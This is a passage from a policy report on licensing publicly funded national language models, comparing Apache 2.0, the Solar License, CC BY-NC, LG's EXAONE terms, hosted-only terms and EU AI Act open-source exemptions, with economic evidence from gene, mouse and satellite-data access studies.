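On 19 December 2025, Norway's National Library signed an agreement with Kopinor, an organisation that represents authors and publishers. Under Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026), the library can train language models on Norwegian newspaper text for 45 million kroner a year, adjusted for inflation. The agreement also gives Kopinor a say in the models' release terms.

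The agreement includes the licence as an appendix, so the library can't later publish a model trained on this text under Apache 2.0. Universities that train models on the text, or modify the library's models, have to use the agreement's licence when they share them.

The licence starts from Apache 2.0. It is free, and companies can use, change and sell the models. The National Library of Norway gives two main reasons why it is still not open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which allows no limits on purpose:

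- Users must not intentionally recreate training material with the model.
- They must not use the model or its output for services whose main purpose is to replace access to the licensed newspapers, unless they have a separate agreement with the copyright holders.

Anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must pass on these restrictions. In this report's terms, the licence is use-restricted.

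The newspaper clause is fairly narrow. A company selling a daily digest of newspaper reports would need a deal with the publishers, but a homework assistant that pupils occasionally asked about the news would not, because replacing newspapers isn't its main purpose. This matters for the library's Borealis models, which it expanded in August 2026, because Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026) describes a chatbot for school homework as one use. Publishers covered by the agreement are exempt from the newspaper clause unless they withdraw their work, which gives them a reason to stay in.

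The agreement also bars the library from sharing the training text with third parties, so a model trained on that text can never be a fully open release.

In return, the library gets more legal certainty than PLLuM's developers had. Kopinor will generally cover claims from rights holders over uses the agreement allows, and models that are already public stay public if the agreement ends. The Polish lawyers expected most publishers to offer time-limited licences, which fit badly with Apache 2.0 because it never expires. A developer negotiating for text should ask for a term like the Norwegian one that keeps released models public after the agreement ends.

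In exchange, the library must look for breaches, send written warnings and end the licence of anyone who ignores them. A public body that copies this arrangement needs to budget for this enforcement as well as for the text.

### What opt-in data cost GPT-NL

Norway's agreement puts no condition on the data that a base model learned from before the library trained it further. GPT-NL's developers went further, training a model from scratch on text they had positive permission to use. The Dutch research organisation TNO leads the project, which started with a budget of €13.5 million. The training data includes public-domain and openly licensed text, government data, and material licensed from its owners, including decades of archives from the commercial news publishers. The developers did not use ordinary web pages, although Article 4 would have let them use any whose owners had not opted out.

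Edwin Rijgersberg, who led the GPT-NL project at the Netherlands Forensic Institute until September 2025, estimated that the model's Dutch training data came to less than 55 billion tokens. HPLT, an EU-funded collection of web text, has more than 150 billion Dutch tokens.

In June 2026 Rijgersberg analysed benchmark results that TNO had published in a technical document. The benchmarks compared GPT-NL with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama 2 7B and the newer Mistral Small 3.2 on four Dutch tests: factual knowledge, summarising, reading comprehension and judging whether sentences are grammatical. At least two of the three beat GPT-NL on every test, although none was built specifically for Dutch. On factual knowledge, GPT-NL did barely better than random guessing.

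These results don't isolate the effect of the data policy, because the other developers also had different budgets and methods. Keller therefore looked for a model whose makers also took copyright seriously, and chose Apertus-8B. The Apertus team used web text but removed the pages of owners who had opted out. Apertus beat GPT-NL on all four tests, scoring 41.46 for factual knowledge, where guessing scores about zero. Apertus has 8 billion parameters and GPT-NL has 26 billion, according to a presentation by GPT-NL (2026).

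Keller concludes that GPT-NL's opt-in policy, rather than compliance with copyright law, limits its performance. The evidence supports this but doesn't prove it. Keller notes that the comparison was not a controlled experiment, because Apertus had a larger and different corpus and the models differ in other ways. GPT-NL was also scored before instruction tuning, which might raise its scores a little. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without the web text.

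In TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), product manager Saskia Lensink says GPT-NL already summarises better than older models such as "ChatGPT-3", but TNO gives no scores to support this. In Keller's comparison, GPT-NL scores about 61 for summarising, which is the practical minimum on that measure and roughly what a small model that can't summarise Dutch would get.

The project justifies opt-in more by trust than by benchmark scores. Its customers, which include public bodies that handle confidential material, can find out where the training data came from. Publishers who had watched AI companies take their articles without payment agreed to contribute their archives in return for technical safeguards and a share of any licence revenue. Lensink argues that the model doesn't have to match the best in the world, only to be useful in practice. In February 2026 TNO was starting trials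 with five organisations, some of which planned to compare GPT-NL with the models they already used. Those comparisons will be a better test of its usefulness than general benchmarks.

The developers also found that consent is hard to withdraw. They first planned to let data owners leave at any time, but they can't retrain the model for every request. Instead, an owner who leaves gets either measures to keep its content out of the model's answers or continued payment until a new version replaces the model.

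Opt-in data gives a project goodwill and access to archives that aren't on the open web, but it doesn't make a model more lawful than one trained under Article 4 with the opt-outs respected. A project could license those archives and still use web text whose owners haven't objected. For most funders that looks like the better choice, unless publishers refuse to take part on those terms.

### Terms that come with a base model

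A base model's licence applies to its weights, so a developer who copies only the design doesn't take on the licence. GPT-NL uses an architecture based on Llama 3, but its developers trained their own weights. The PLLuM team also trained a model from random starting values, using Mistral's 7-billion-parameter design. The model wrote grammatical Polish but made up a lot of facts, and other models of its size performed much better. The team had about 180 billion tokens, while developers of mainly English models typically use trillions. The team went back to adapting existing weights and accepted their licences.

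PLLuM's 18 published models show how the terms on the text and the base model combine:

| Models | Base model | Polish text | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLLuM-12B, PLLuM-8x7B | Mistral Nemo, Mixtral (Apache 2.0) | Cleared | Apache 2.0 |
| PLLuM-12B-nc, PLLuM-8x7B-nc | Mistral Nemo, Mixtral (Apache 2.0) | Full research corpus | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B, Llama-PLLuM-70B | Llama 3.1 | Cleared | Llama 3.1 |

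The PLLuM team could not have released its Llama versions under Apache 2.0, even though the training text posed no obstacle. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires anyone who distributes a derived model to pass on its terms and to put "Llama" at the start of the model's name. The team did both. Google's terms for the first three generations of Gemma similarly require developers to pass on a list of forbidden uses. Mistral has published some models under Apache 2.0 and others for research only, so a developer has to check the licence of the particular model.

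A developer can add conditions to a permissively licensed base model but can't remove conditions from a restricted one. Norway's library adds conditions. When it starts from somebody else's model, both licences bind the user. The library's extra restrictions apply only to its own version, so anyone who objects to the newspaper clause can still use the original base model on its original terms.

The check also has to cover any earlier models that the base model was built on. An early PLLuM model started from Qra, an older Polish model that was built on another company's weights. A developer who read only Qra's licence could miss a condition in the licence for those weights.

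Model makers sometimes loosen their terms later, but the new terms may cover only a new version. Mistral released its September 2024 version of Mistral Small for research only, then published a new version under Apache 2.0 in January 2025. Models built on the September weights remained under the original terms. Similarly, LG switched to Apache 2.0 with K-EXAONE 2.0, but a company that adapted the first K-EXAONE still needs LG's agreement to sell the result. The company can start again from the newer weights, but it will have to pay for the further training and testing a second time.

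A maker can change the licence on existing weights, as Microsoft did in January 2024 when it moved its small model Phi-2 from research-only terms to the MIT licence. Developers who had already adapted Phi-2 could then release their versions commercially, provided their own data allowed it. Such a change would not help PLLuM's non-commercial models, because their base models already have Apache 2.0 licences and the restriction comes from the Polish text.

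## Reading what each kind of licence permits and forbids

Once a developer has checked which licences its data and base model allow, it has to read them closely, because two licences with the same label can give users quite different rights. Most users want to know whether they can run the model, modify it, share their version, sell it, host it for other people, and train other models on its outputs.

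### Apache 2.0

The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004) is a software licence much older than today's language models. Under Section 2, its main permission, each contributor gives the user a free, worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence to copy the work, make derivative works from it, and distribute or sublicense the results. The section has no list of approved purposes, so a school, a bank and a weapons maker all get the same rights.

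A university might publish a model's weights while holding a patent on the method for running them. If the licence covered only copyright, the university could still sue its users for infringing the patent. Under section 3 of Apache 2.0, contributors also license any of their patents that their contribution necessarily infringes. A user who sues, claiming that the work infringes a patent, loses this patent licence but keeps the copyright licence.

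That is the only termination clause in Apache 2.0. If a user breaks another condition, for example by stripping the copyright notices before passing the model on, the owner can sue for copyright infringement, assuming copyright covers the weights at all.

Section 4 requires anyone who passes on the model, modified or not, to include the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing notices, including the contents of any NOTICE file. These duties apply only to people who distribute copies. A company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access through an API doesn't distribute copies, so it doesn't even have to tell its customers which model they are using.

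Section 4 also lets people release a modified version under different terms. A firm can take a model that taxpayers funded, fine-tune it and sell the result under a closed licence, and the public has no right to the improvements. Some funders want this because it gives local firms a reason to invest. A funder that wants the improvements shared needs a share-alike licence.

Apache 2.0 has no terms on what the software produces, so users may train other models on the outputs.

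Section 6 lets a company say that its product is based on Apertus, but not brand the product as Apertus.

#### No warranty

Under section 7, the user gets the model "as is", with no promise that it works, suits the user's purpose or doesn't infringe other people's rights. Section 8 rules out most claims for damages, except where the law forbids this, as with deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

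The Apache licence does not promise that a model respects other people's rights, which matters most for language models. If a newspaper sues a hospital because the hospital's model reproduced an article, the licence gives the hospital no way to recover its costs from the developer, even if the developer was careless about its training data. A public body that adopts an Apache-licensed model should therefore ask to see the developer's training data records.

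It can also buy the guarantee from someone else. Section 9 lets a redistributor charge for support or a warranty if it does so on its own responsibility and covers the original contributors against any resulting claims. A regional IT firm could sell a supported version of a national model to town halls that can't accept software "as is".

### Apertus adds an acceptable use policy

People who download Apertus 1.5 from its official page accept both Apache 2.0 and an acceptable use policy. A discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum quotes parts of the policy for the first version of Apertus, and at least two of the policy's clauses go further than Apache 2.0.

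The first is an indemnity, a promise to cover somebody else's losses. Users agree to defend the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL against third-party claims over their use of the model, and to pay the costs. Apache 2.0 protects the developers from claims by their own users. The indemnity also protects them if, say, a patient sues ETH Zurich over a letter that a clinic wrote with Apertus. The clinic would have to pay for the defence and any damages.

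This is a reasonable request from a university that earns nothing from the clinic. But the quoted text sets no limit on the amount, and a public body may need special approval before it promises to pay an unlimited bill. An official who has heard only that Apertus is "under Apache 2.0" would not expect to need this approval.

The second clause concerns personal data. If the model produces information about identifiable people, the user handles it as an "independent controller", the term in data protection law for whoever decides why and how to use the data. A council is therefore responsible if its chatbot makes false statements about a resident. This would probably be the case under data protection law anyway, and one forum contributor wondered why a policy needs to tell people to obey laws that already bind them.

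Apertus 1.5 has its own edition of the policy, so a user moving up from the first version should compare the two.

#### Why the next recipient need not accept the policy

Another forum comment describes a limit on what the policy can do. Suppose a company called Alder downloads Apertus, clicks "Agree" and posts an unmodified copy on its website with the Apache licence attached. A second company, Birch, downloads that copy.

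Alder has agreed to both documents, so both still bind it. Birch gets its rights under Apache 2.0, which lets Alder redistribute the model without attaching any other document. Birch has never accepted the policy, so it owes the universities no indemnity.

If the universities made Alder promise to pass the policy on, they would have a claim against Alder if it broke that promise, but Birch still wouldn't have agreed to anything. An acceptable use policy beside a permissive licence therefore binds only the first recipient. It can still be useful, since many organisations download from the official page, but a developer shouldn't count on it to stop someone determined to misuse the model.

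A condition is more likely to reach later recipients if it is in the licence itself, as it is in Norway's NB-License and Upstage's licence.

### The Solar License

Upstage (2026) copied almost all of Apache 2.0 into its Solar License, including the copyright and patent permissions and the disclaimer of warranty. Section 4(e) adds a requirement that anyone who distributes or "makes available" a derived AI model must use the "Solar" name and the "Built with Solar" notice.

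The preamble calls these terms "minimum strategic conditions" for expanding the technology worldwide. In effect, Upstage lets competitors use the model and gets advertising in return. The rest of the licence does not restrict what the model can be used for.

The words "make available" may extend the condition to hosting. Under Apache 2.0, a firm that fine-tunes a model and offers it only through an API does not have to name that model. Under the Solar License, the same firm has probably made a derived model available, so it would have to use the required name and notice.

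The terms are less clear for models trained on text that Solar generated. Section 4(e) covers models "created, trained, fine-tuned, or otherwise improved" using Solar, which seems broad enough to include them. But the new model must also be a derivative work, and the licence doesn't specify whether training on another model's text makes it one. A developer in this position should ask Upstage before choosing a name.

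Naming rules can also conflict. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence requires models trained on Llama's outputs to have names that start with "Llama". If a developer fine-tuned Solar on examples that Llama 3.1 wrote, the new model's name would have to start with both "Solar" and "Llama". The developer could avoid this by using a permissively licensed model to write the examples.

### CC BY-NC 4.0

Creative Commons wrote CC BY-NC 4.0 for creative works such as photographs and articles. Poland's PLLuM consortium uses it for the models it trained on uncleared text. Users may copy, share and adapt the licensed material only for non-commercial purposes, and must credit the creator, link to the licence and indicate any changes.

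A CC BY-NC licence is irrevocable, so a ministry that releases a model under it can't later stop a university from using the model non-commercially. A user who breaks a condition loses the rights automatically, but gets them back by correcting the breach within 30 days of discovering it.

CC BY-NC differs from Apache 2.0 in two important ways. It grants no patent rights, so a research group could have permission to copy the weights but not to use a patented method needed to run them. Its non-commercial restriction also applies to everyone who receives a copy, because each recipient gets an offer directly from the original licensor on the same terms.

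The licence restricts only uses that need permission under copyright and similar rights, such as the EU's database right. If none of these rights turns out to cover model weights, a company could use the model commercially without breaking the licence. A developer that needs to keep companies out should also have users sign an agreement, or choose a controlled licence.

CC BY-NC also has no rule about outputs. It applies to the person who runs the model, who must do so for a non-commercial purpose. It does not apply to someone who buys a story that a hobbyist wrote with the model, because the buyer has never used the weights.

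### Who counts as non-commercial?

The licence defines non-commercial as "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". According to Creative Commons' *NonCommercial interpretation*, this depends on the use, not the type of user, so a company's use can be non-commercial and a charity's can be commercial. Not all educational uses count as non-commercial.

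A non-commercial licence that depends on the purpose of each use is hard to apply in a public hospital. Research on how well the model summarises patient records is almost certainly non-commercial. Writing discharge letters probably is too, because the main purpose is to care for patients, even though the hospital receives money for treating them. But if the hospital uses the same model to find the billing codes that bring in the most money from insurers, the purpose is payment. The hospital would need to approve each use separately and stop staff who use the model for letters from also using it for billing, which few hospital IT departments will want to do.

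A public broadcaster has a different problem, because its purposes change over time. Using the model to subtitle the evening news for deaf viewers looks non-commercial. A year later, the broadcaster sells the programme, with its subtitles, to a foreign channel. It didn't plan that sale when it ran the model, and the licence on the weights may not cover the subtitles in any case. But if it had subtitled the programme in order to sell it, the use would have been commercial. An outsider could not tell from the subtitles which had happened. Advertising on the broadcaster's website makes it even harder to decide whether the use is commercial.

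During a publicly funded project, university researchers can adapt a model with a non-commercial licence and publish the result. If some of them then start a company to sell it, they probably need a commercial licence before they earn anything, because building a prototype for future customers is already intended for commercial advantage. It is unclear whether they first need that licence when they register the company, when they pitch to investors or when they first discuss the idea in the lab.

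The founders can ask for permission, since a developer can also offer the same model on commercial terms. This might not help with PLLuM's non-commercial models, because the consortium never cleared much of the training text for commercial use. The founders would do better to build on the consortium's permissively licensed models from the start.

Creative Commons argues that the definition is flexible on purpose, since no list could cover every case, and that conflicts over its meaning seem to be few. That is fair for lawsuits, but a hospital lawyer who isn't sure will usually refuse permission, and no one records the refusal as a conflict. Creative Commons itself suggests that policymakers consider less restrictive licences for publicly funded material.

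A project that still wants a non-commercial licence can remove much of the doubt by granting extra permission, such as "any public hospital may use this model for patient care". It can't narrow the licence the same way, because an announcement on its website that broadcasters count as commercial doesn't become part of the licence.

### LG's stricter version of "non-commercial"

Companies that write their own non-commercial licences often want more control than CC BY-NC gives them. For example, the "NC" edition of the LG Management Development Institute's *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.2*, an older LG licence, barred users from building competing models. An official might find similar terms in other licences labelled "NC".

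The EXAONE licence limits the model to research and education. Users may publish their findings and enter non-commercial competitions, but they must give any modified model a name that starts with "EXAONE".

The licence defines "output" as anything the model generates, even after the user has edited it. LG claims no rights in this output, but users promise not to use it commercially. A researcher who generated Korean exam questions with EXAONE could not sell the questions, even though they would own any rights in them. A company that found the questions online would probably be free to use them, because it made no promise to LG.

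The ban on competing models would also apply to a public project. If a university used EXAONE's answers to fine-tune a national model, that model could well compete with LG's, even if the university gave it away. CC BY-NC would not impose such a ban on the university.

Several other clauses would be surprising to anyone used to Creative Commons licences:

- LG owns the modifications. A university that spent its own grant on adapting the model would have no ownership of the adapted version.
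- LG can revoke the licence, as it could with the first K-EXAONE. It can also change the terms at any time by posting new ones, which users accept by continuing to use the model.
- Users must cover LG's losses from claims over the model or its output. This is the same kind of duty as in the Apertus policy.
- Users must not try to derive the model's "underlying ideas, algorithms, or structure", except where the law allows it. Scientists who study how models work internally try to do exactly this.

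The agreement also seems to contradict itself. One clause lets users distribute the model and their modified versions if they include a copy of the agreement, but the next forbids "external distribution" without LG's written consent. A cautious university would ask LG before posting anything, which defeats much of the purpose of a public research licence.

### Hosted-only terms

The terms of a hosted-only model are a contract, usually called terms of service or terms of use. The operator can refuse access to anyone who hasn't accepted them, which avoids the problem with the Apertus policy.

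National models that are available only as a service seem to be rare, which makes sense because governments often pay for a model to stop depending on somebody else's servers. The clearest example among the projects covered so far is K-EXAONE 2.5, though LG had already published the weights of the previous version. The Qatar Computing Research Institute developed Fanar, an Arabic model, with sponsorship from the Qatari government. It offers Fanar through a chat website and an API, but has also published weights for some Fanar models.

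Inception, the Abu Dhabi company behind the Arabic and English model Jais, runs a hosted version under its own *Terms of Use*. Users may not bypass the safety measures or use the outputs to develop models that compete with Jais. They also need consent before prompting the model to imitate the protected characteristics of an author, musician or broadcaster. The consent rule would be almost impossible to enforce on downloaded weights, but the operator of a hosted model can look for such prompts in its logs.

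The other is a public service without a national model. The *UT HPC LLM Inference API Terms of Use* cover access to language models that the University of Tartu, an Estonian public university, provides through its computing centre. Customers accept the terms by using the service. The centre's general terms of service and privacy policy also apply, and the API terms prevail over the general terms if they conflict. Customers therefore have three documents to read, compared with one for a person who downloads an Apache-licensed model.

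A government planning a hosted-only release would have to write its own terms and think carefully about whether to ban training competing models. The ban makes sense for a company that wants to protect its product, but a state that wants a stronger local AI industry would be stopping local firms from using the national model to improve their own.

### Which licences qualify for the EU's exemptions

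The AI Act's documentation duties, and the open-source exemptions from some of them, also apply to providers outside the EU that place models on the EU market, as the article on scope in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Swiss and Korean projects therefore need to check both.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

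A language model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, roughly the amount needed to train a model with a billion parameters. Nearly any national model trained from scratch will exceed this threshold. A project that adapts a base model becomes a provider only if its further training uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. PLLuM, which added at most a few hundred billion tokens to models probably trained on trillions, would be far below that share.

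#### The test

The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The European Commission gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- It limits use to non-commercial purposes or research.
- It forbids distributing the model or parts of it.
- It requires an extra licence once a product has a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence does this at 700 million a month.
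- It requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

CC BY-NC and LG's NC licence therefore fail, while Apache 2.0 passes. The licence on the first K-EXAONE also fails, because it requires a separate agreement for commercial distribution.

The Solar License probably passes as well. Developers may require attribution, and a fixed name is a strong form of it, although the guidelines mention only milder forms, such as crediting the authors and keeping copyright notices.

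The EU's test also lets a licence forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups. This makes the test looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition, so a licence that bans building weapons could meet the EU's test but not the Initiative's. The newspaper clause in Norway's NB-License protects publishers rather than public safety, so it would probably fail both tests.

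Because the Act also requires public weights, every hosted-only model fails the test, even a free one, while a weights-only release can pass.

Finally, the developer must not make money from access to the model. It can still charge for optional support, and it can sell a premium version, for example through an API, without losing the exemption for a free version whose weights it has published.

#### Apertus and the email address

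The Commission treats a demand for personal data much like a demand for money, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing from it. Apertus 1.5's developers ask users for an email address and username before download. If they use the addresses only to warn people about security problems, the exemption should still apply. It might not if they also use them to send a newsletter or study who their users are.

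This is a problem for the project, because its acceptable use policy binds people only if they click "Agree". The policy's indemnity might also be a problem, since the guidelines allow few conditions on use beyond attribution, share-alike terms and safety restrictions.

The Swiss developers have made this question less important by publishing documentation for the AI Act anyway, as the Swiss AI Initiative notes on the model's page. That seems sensible for any public project, because most of the exempt paperwork describes how the developer trained and tested the model, which a funder should want to know in any case.

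#### Size can cancel the exemption

The exemptions don't apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. The larger Apertus 1.5 model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 17 trillion tokens, which gives about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 70% of the limit. A third generation of the same size trained on 50% more text would pass the limit. The developers would then have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks, however open the licence was.

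#### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It did not alter the articles containing these exemptions, but it changed a neighbouring rule that matters to open projects.

Companies that build high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must have a written agreement with their suppliers on the information and technical access the companies need. The amended rule lists AI models among the things a supplier might provide. People who publish tools and components under an open-source licence don't need such an agreement, but this exception doesn't cover general-purpose models. The amendment also adds fines for breaking the rule.

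It is hard to see how this will work for open weights, since a model's developer can't know which of thousands of downloaders is building recruitment software. Before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, a public project could publish a standard agreement that companies building such software can sign and return.

#### If the licence doesn't qualify

A project whose licence fails the test can still release its model. It has to do the following work, which an exempt project can skip:

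1. Write technical documentation on the model, including how the team trained and tested it and what the evaluations found. The project keeps this up to date and gives it to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request.
2. Prepare information for companies that want to build the model into their own systems, and keep that up to date too.
3. If the project is outside the EU, appoint a representative inside it.

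Every provider, exempt or not, must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs from text and data mining, and must publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission kept these duties for open models because people can learn little about a model's training data from its licence.

The easiest way to show compliance is to follow a code of practice that the AI Office and the member states' AI board have judged adequate. A project that doesn't follow one has to explain its measures and can expect more questions. Those questions are now a practical concern because the procedural rules for evaluations and fines, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), came into force on 10 August 2026.

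The extra work might take a small team a few weeks, or much less if it kept good records during training. That work is minor compared with the licence's effect on users, so the exemption alone is a poor reason to choose one licence over another.

### The rights side by side

The table compares the main texts. People who accepted the Apertus policy have the rights in the Apache column along with the policy's duties.

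| Right | Apache 2.0 | Solar License | CC BY-NC 4.0 | EXAONE 1.2-NC | Hosted-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model | Yes | Yes | Non-commercial only | Research and education only | Through the operator's service |
| Modify it | Yes | Yes | Non-commercial only | Research and education only; LG owns the result | No, unless the operator offers it |
| Share a modified version | Yes, with notices; own terms allowed | Yes, with "Solar" at the start of the name | Non-commercial only, with credit | Unclear; the clauses conflict | No |
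| Sell it | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Host it for others | Yes, without naming it | Yes; modified versions probably need the "Solar" name | Non-commercial only | No commercial service | Depends on the terms; K-EXAONE 2.5 lets users build services |
| Train other models on outputs | Yes | Yes, but the naming rule may apply | No rule on outputs, but running the model must be non-commercial | Non-commercial only, and no models that compete with LG's | Depends on the terms; Jais bans competing models |
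| EU open-source exemptions | Yes, below the systemic-risk limit | Probably | No | No | No |

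## Deciding what companies and public bodies may do with the model

The practical effects of a licence are easiest to see by comparing four kinds of user: a start-up that wants to sell a product, a bank that can't send its customers' letters to an outside company, a municipality that wants to answer residents' questions, and a foreign cloud company that wants to sell access to the model. The table assumes that none of them has a separate deal with the developer.

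| User | Permissive licence | Use-restricted licence | Non-commercial licence | Hosted-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up selling a product | Can build and sell it | Can, unless the product serves a forbidden purpose | Cannot | Can if the terms allow it, but depends on the operator |
| Bank working in-house | Can | Usually can | Cannot | Cannot, because the data leaves the bank |
| Municipality | Can | Usually can | Probably can with its own staff; doubtful with a contractor | Can, for data it may send out |
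| Foreign cloud company | Can host and sell access | Usually can, with duties such as naming the model | Cannot | Cannot |

A weights-only release under Apache 2.0 serves these users about as well as a fully open one that includes the training data, unless they want to retrain the model from the beginning.

The bank loses most from a hosted-only release. It could have run the first K-EXAONE internally, but it can't send its letters to the API for K-EXAONE 2.5, even though access is free.

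A non-commercial licence can cause problems for a municipality that relies on outside suppliers. Most towns employ no one who can run a language model, so they hire an IT firm, which does the work for money. It is unclear whether this would count as the town's use or the firm's. The firm also couldn't safely sell the resulting product to other towns, so it has less reason to bid.

### Who gains from a permissive release

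Critics of permissive release point out that a global cloud company can take the weights of a model that taxpayers paid for, run them on hardware that no local firm can match, and keep its improvements private. Supporters answer that large cloud companies already have better models, and that restrictions mostly stop small local firms, which can't afford to hire a lawyer or negotiate.

The cloud company's profit from hosting is probably limited, because its rivals can host the same weights. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that open models cost about 84% less to access than closed ones, which they attribute to competition among hosts. If several companies host a Polish model, most of the benefit should reach their customers through low prices, and most people who need a Polish model are in Poland. The cloud company can still profit by selling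 storage and other services to the same customers.

A share-alike licence would not necessarily make the company publish its improvements. These licences usually apply when someone distributes a copy, and a company that only hosts the model does not distribute one. The licence would have to cover hosted use explicitly.

A developer could also restrict only large firms, as Meta does with its user limit for Llama 3.1. A national project could set a much lower limit, such as €10 million a year in revenue from hosting the model, so that start-ups below it would not need permission. Such a licence would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition or pass the EU's exemption test. It might also worry a start-up that hopes to sell itself to a large company.

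### Evidence from genes, mice and satellite images

Nobody seems to have released the same model under two licences in comparable countries to compare the effects, but economists have studied how access rules affected other research materials.

The closest parallel to a non-commercial model licence is how the company Celera controlled access to its human gene data between 2001 and 2003. Celera held data on genes that the public Human Genome Project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research without paying, while anyone with a commercial purpose had to negotiate a licence. Once the public project sequenced a gene, everyone could use the data on it freely.

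Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared 1,682 Celera genes with other genes sequenced in the same year. The Celera genes had an average of 1.2 publications by 2009, against 2.1 for the others. About 3% of the Celera genes were used in a diagnostic test, against 5.4% of the others. Part of this gap arose because the public project had targeted medically important genes first. Williams therefore also followed individual genes before and after they became free, and compared Celera genes that became free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003. Across these methods, Celera's terms reduced later research and products by roughly 20 to 30%. At the end of the decade, less was still known about the genes that became free in 2003 than about those that became free in 2002.

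Williams suggests two reasons why Celera and companies with good ideas for tests often didn't agree on a price, though in theory they should have been able to. Celera couldn't see what a test would cost to develop, so the two sides could disagree about how much profit there was to share. Negotiations also tended to start after the company had spent its research money, when it was in a weak position to refuse Celera's demands. A company that foresees this may not start the research.

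Large companies could afford to pay for access. Pharmaceutical firms reportedly paid Celera $5 million to $15 million a year, even though they knew that the data would soon be free. This supports the view that restrictions burden small firms more, although Williams did not measure the effect by company size.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008) examines a narrower change, in the terms for using engineered mice in research. DuPont held patents on two techniques for engineering mice and put strict conditions on academic research with the animals. In agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999, it let academics use the mice without paying royalties or giving DuPont claims on later discoveries, and a non-profit laboratory would supply them. The study compares citations to papers that introduced these mice with citations to papers on mice that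 the agreements didn't cover. Its sample had 2,223 papers, about a tenth of which the agreements affected.

Annual citations to the affected papers rose by 21% more than citations to the others. Most of the increase came from researchers and institutions that had not cited the paper before, and they used the mice to study a wider range of topics. The effect was 15% up to 2003 and 32% from 2004 to 2006, so a project that judges its licence by the first year's uptake may be doing so too early. *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, 2016), the journal version of the study, found that greater openness did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice.

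The most direct evidence on large and small firms comes from satellite images. NASA's Landsat programme photographed some regions years before others because of technical failures and cloud. Nagaraj (2015), in *The Private Impact of Public Maps*, used these accidental differences in timing to study gold exploration from 1950 to 1990. Firms were almost twice as likely to report a new deposit in a region after Landsat had mapped it. Discoveries rose by a factor of 5.8 for small firms and 1.7 for large firms, and small firms' share of discoveries grew from about one in ten to one in four.

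Both sides of the argument about foreign firms could use these figures. Suppose small firms made one of every ten discoveries before mapping and large firms made the other nine. Multiplying these by 5.8 and 1.7 gives about 6 and 15. Small firms gained far more proportionally, but large firms still made over half of the extra discoveries.

Nagaraj also found that where property rights were weak and regulation was uncertain, the images helped large firms but not small ones. This is probably the best evidence for critics of permissive release. In a country where start-ups can't raise money or hire engineers, a free model may mainly help companies that already have both, though a non-commercial licence wouldn't give those start-ups money or engineers.

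A later study of Landsat examined a change in the access terms themselves. Until 1995 a private operator charged $4,400 per image and banned scientists from sharing the images. When the programme returned to the government, the price fell to $2,500 and scientists could share images for free. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, compared places with many good existing images to places with few. They estimate that the change tripled publications about the well-covered places, relative to the others. Scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions benefited disproportionately, and newcomers often studied neglected places near their homes. The price and the sharing rule changed together, so the study can't show how much each mattered.

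### How far these results carry over to models

The Celera study is most like a choice between a non-commercial and a permissive licence. The mouse agreements are more like a move from a closed model to a non-commercial one, since they helped only academics. Almost all the later mouse papers had at least one author at a public institution, so the 21% is almost no evidence about companies. The gold study compares having public information with not having it, whatever the licence.

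These studies also covered materials with few substitutes. A company that wanted a particular gene sequence in 2001 had to accept Celera's terms or wait, whereas a start-up that can't use Motif's model commercially can download an Apache-licensed model from SK Telecom or LG the same day. A restriction on a national model is therefore likely to harm innovation in general less than Celera's terms did, but to reduce use of that particular model more.

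The Celera result should apply more strongly where the national model has no good substitute, which may be the case for SEA-LION in Lao or Khmer. If a model is the only decent one for a language, a non-commercial licence could prevent a product from existing at all.

Restrictions can also be useful if they encourage somebody to create the material. Williams notes that Celera's hope of profit may have sped up the sequencing of the genome, but suggests that a lump-sum reward might have worked better than restrictions. Companies face a similar trade-off with AI models. Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate in *Competing for the Future of AI* that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs to a model's owner. A government that pays for training is in effect offering the lump sum, so it has less reason to accept restrictions as an incentive unless it expects the developer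 to pay for later versions.

### What usage data show about open models

Most evidence on AI models comes from download counts, which don't isolate the effect of a licence. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), a paper on how to choose a model, found that the most downloaded and most liked models on Hugging Face mostly allow commercial use. Its "permissive" category includes the Llama and Gemma licences, which this report classes as use-restricted. The pattern may also arise because companies with strong models tend to allow commercial use.

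Llama's popularity suggests that moderate restrictions don't necessarily put users off. Despite Meta's naming rule and user limit, Llama models had 476 million downloads by March 2026, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026).

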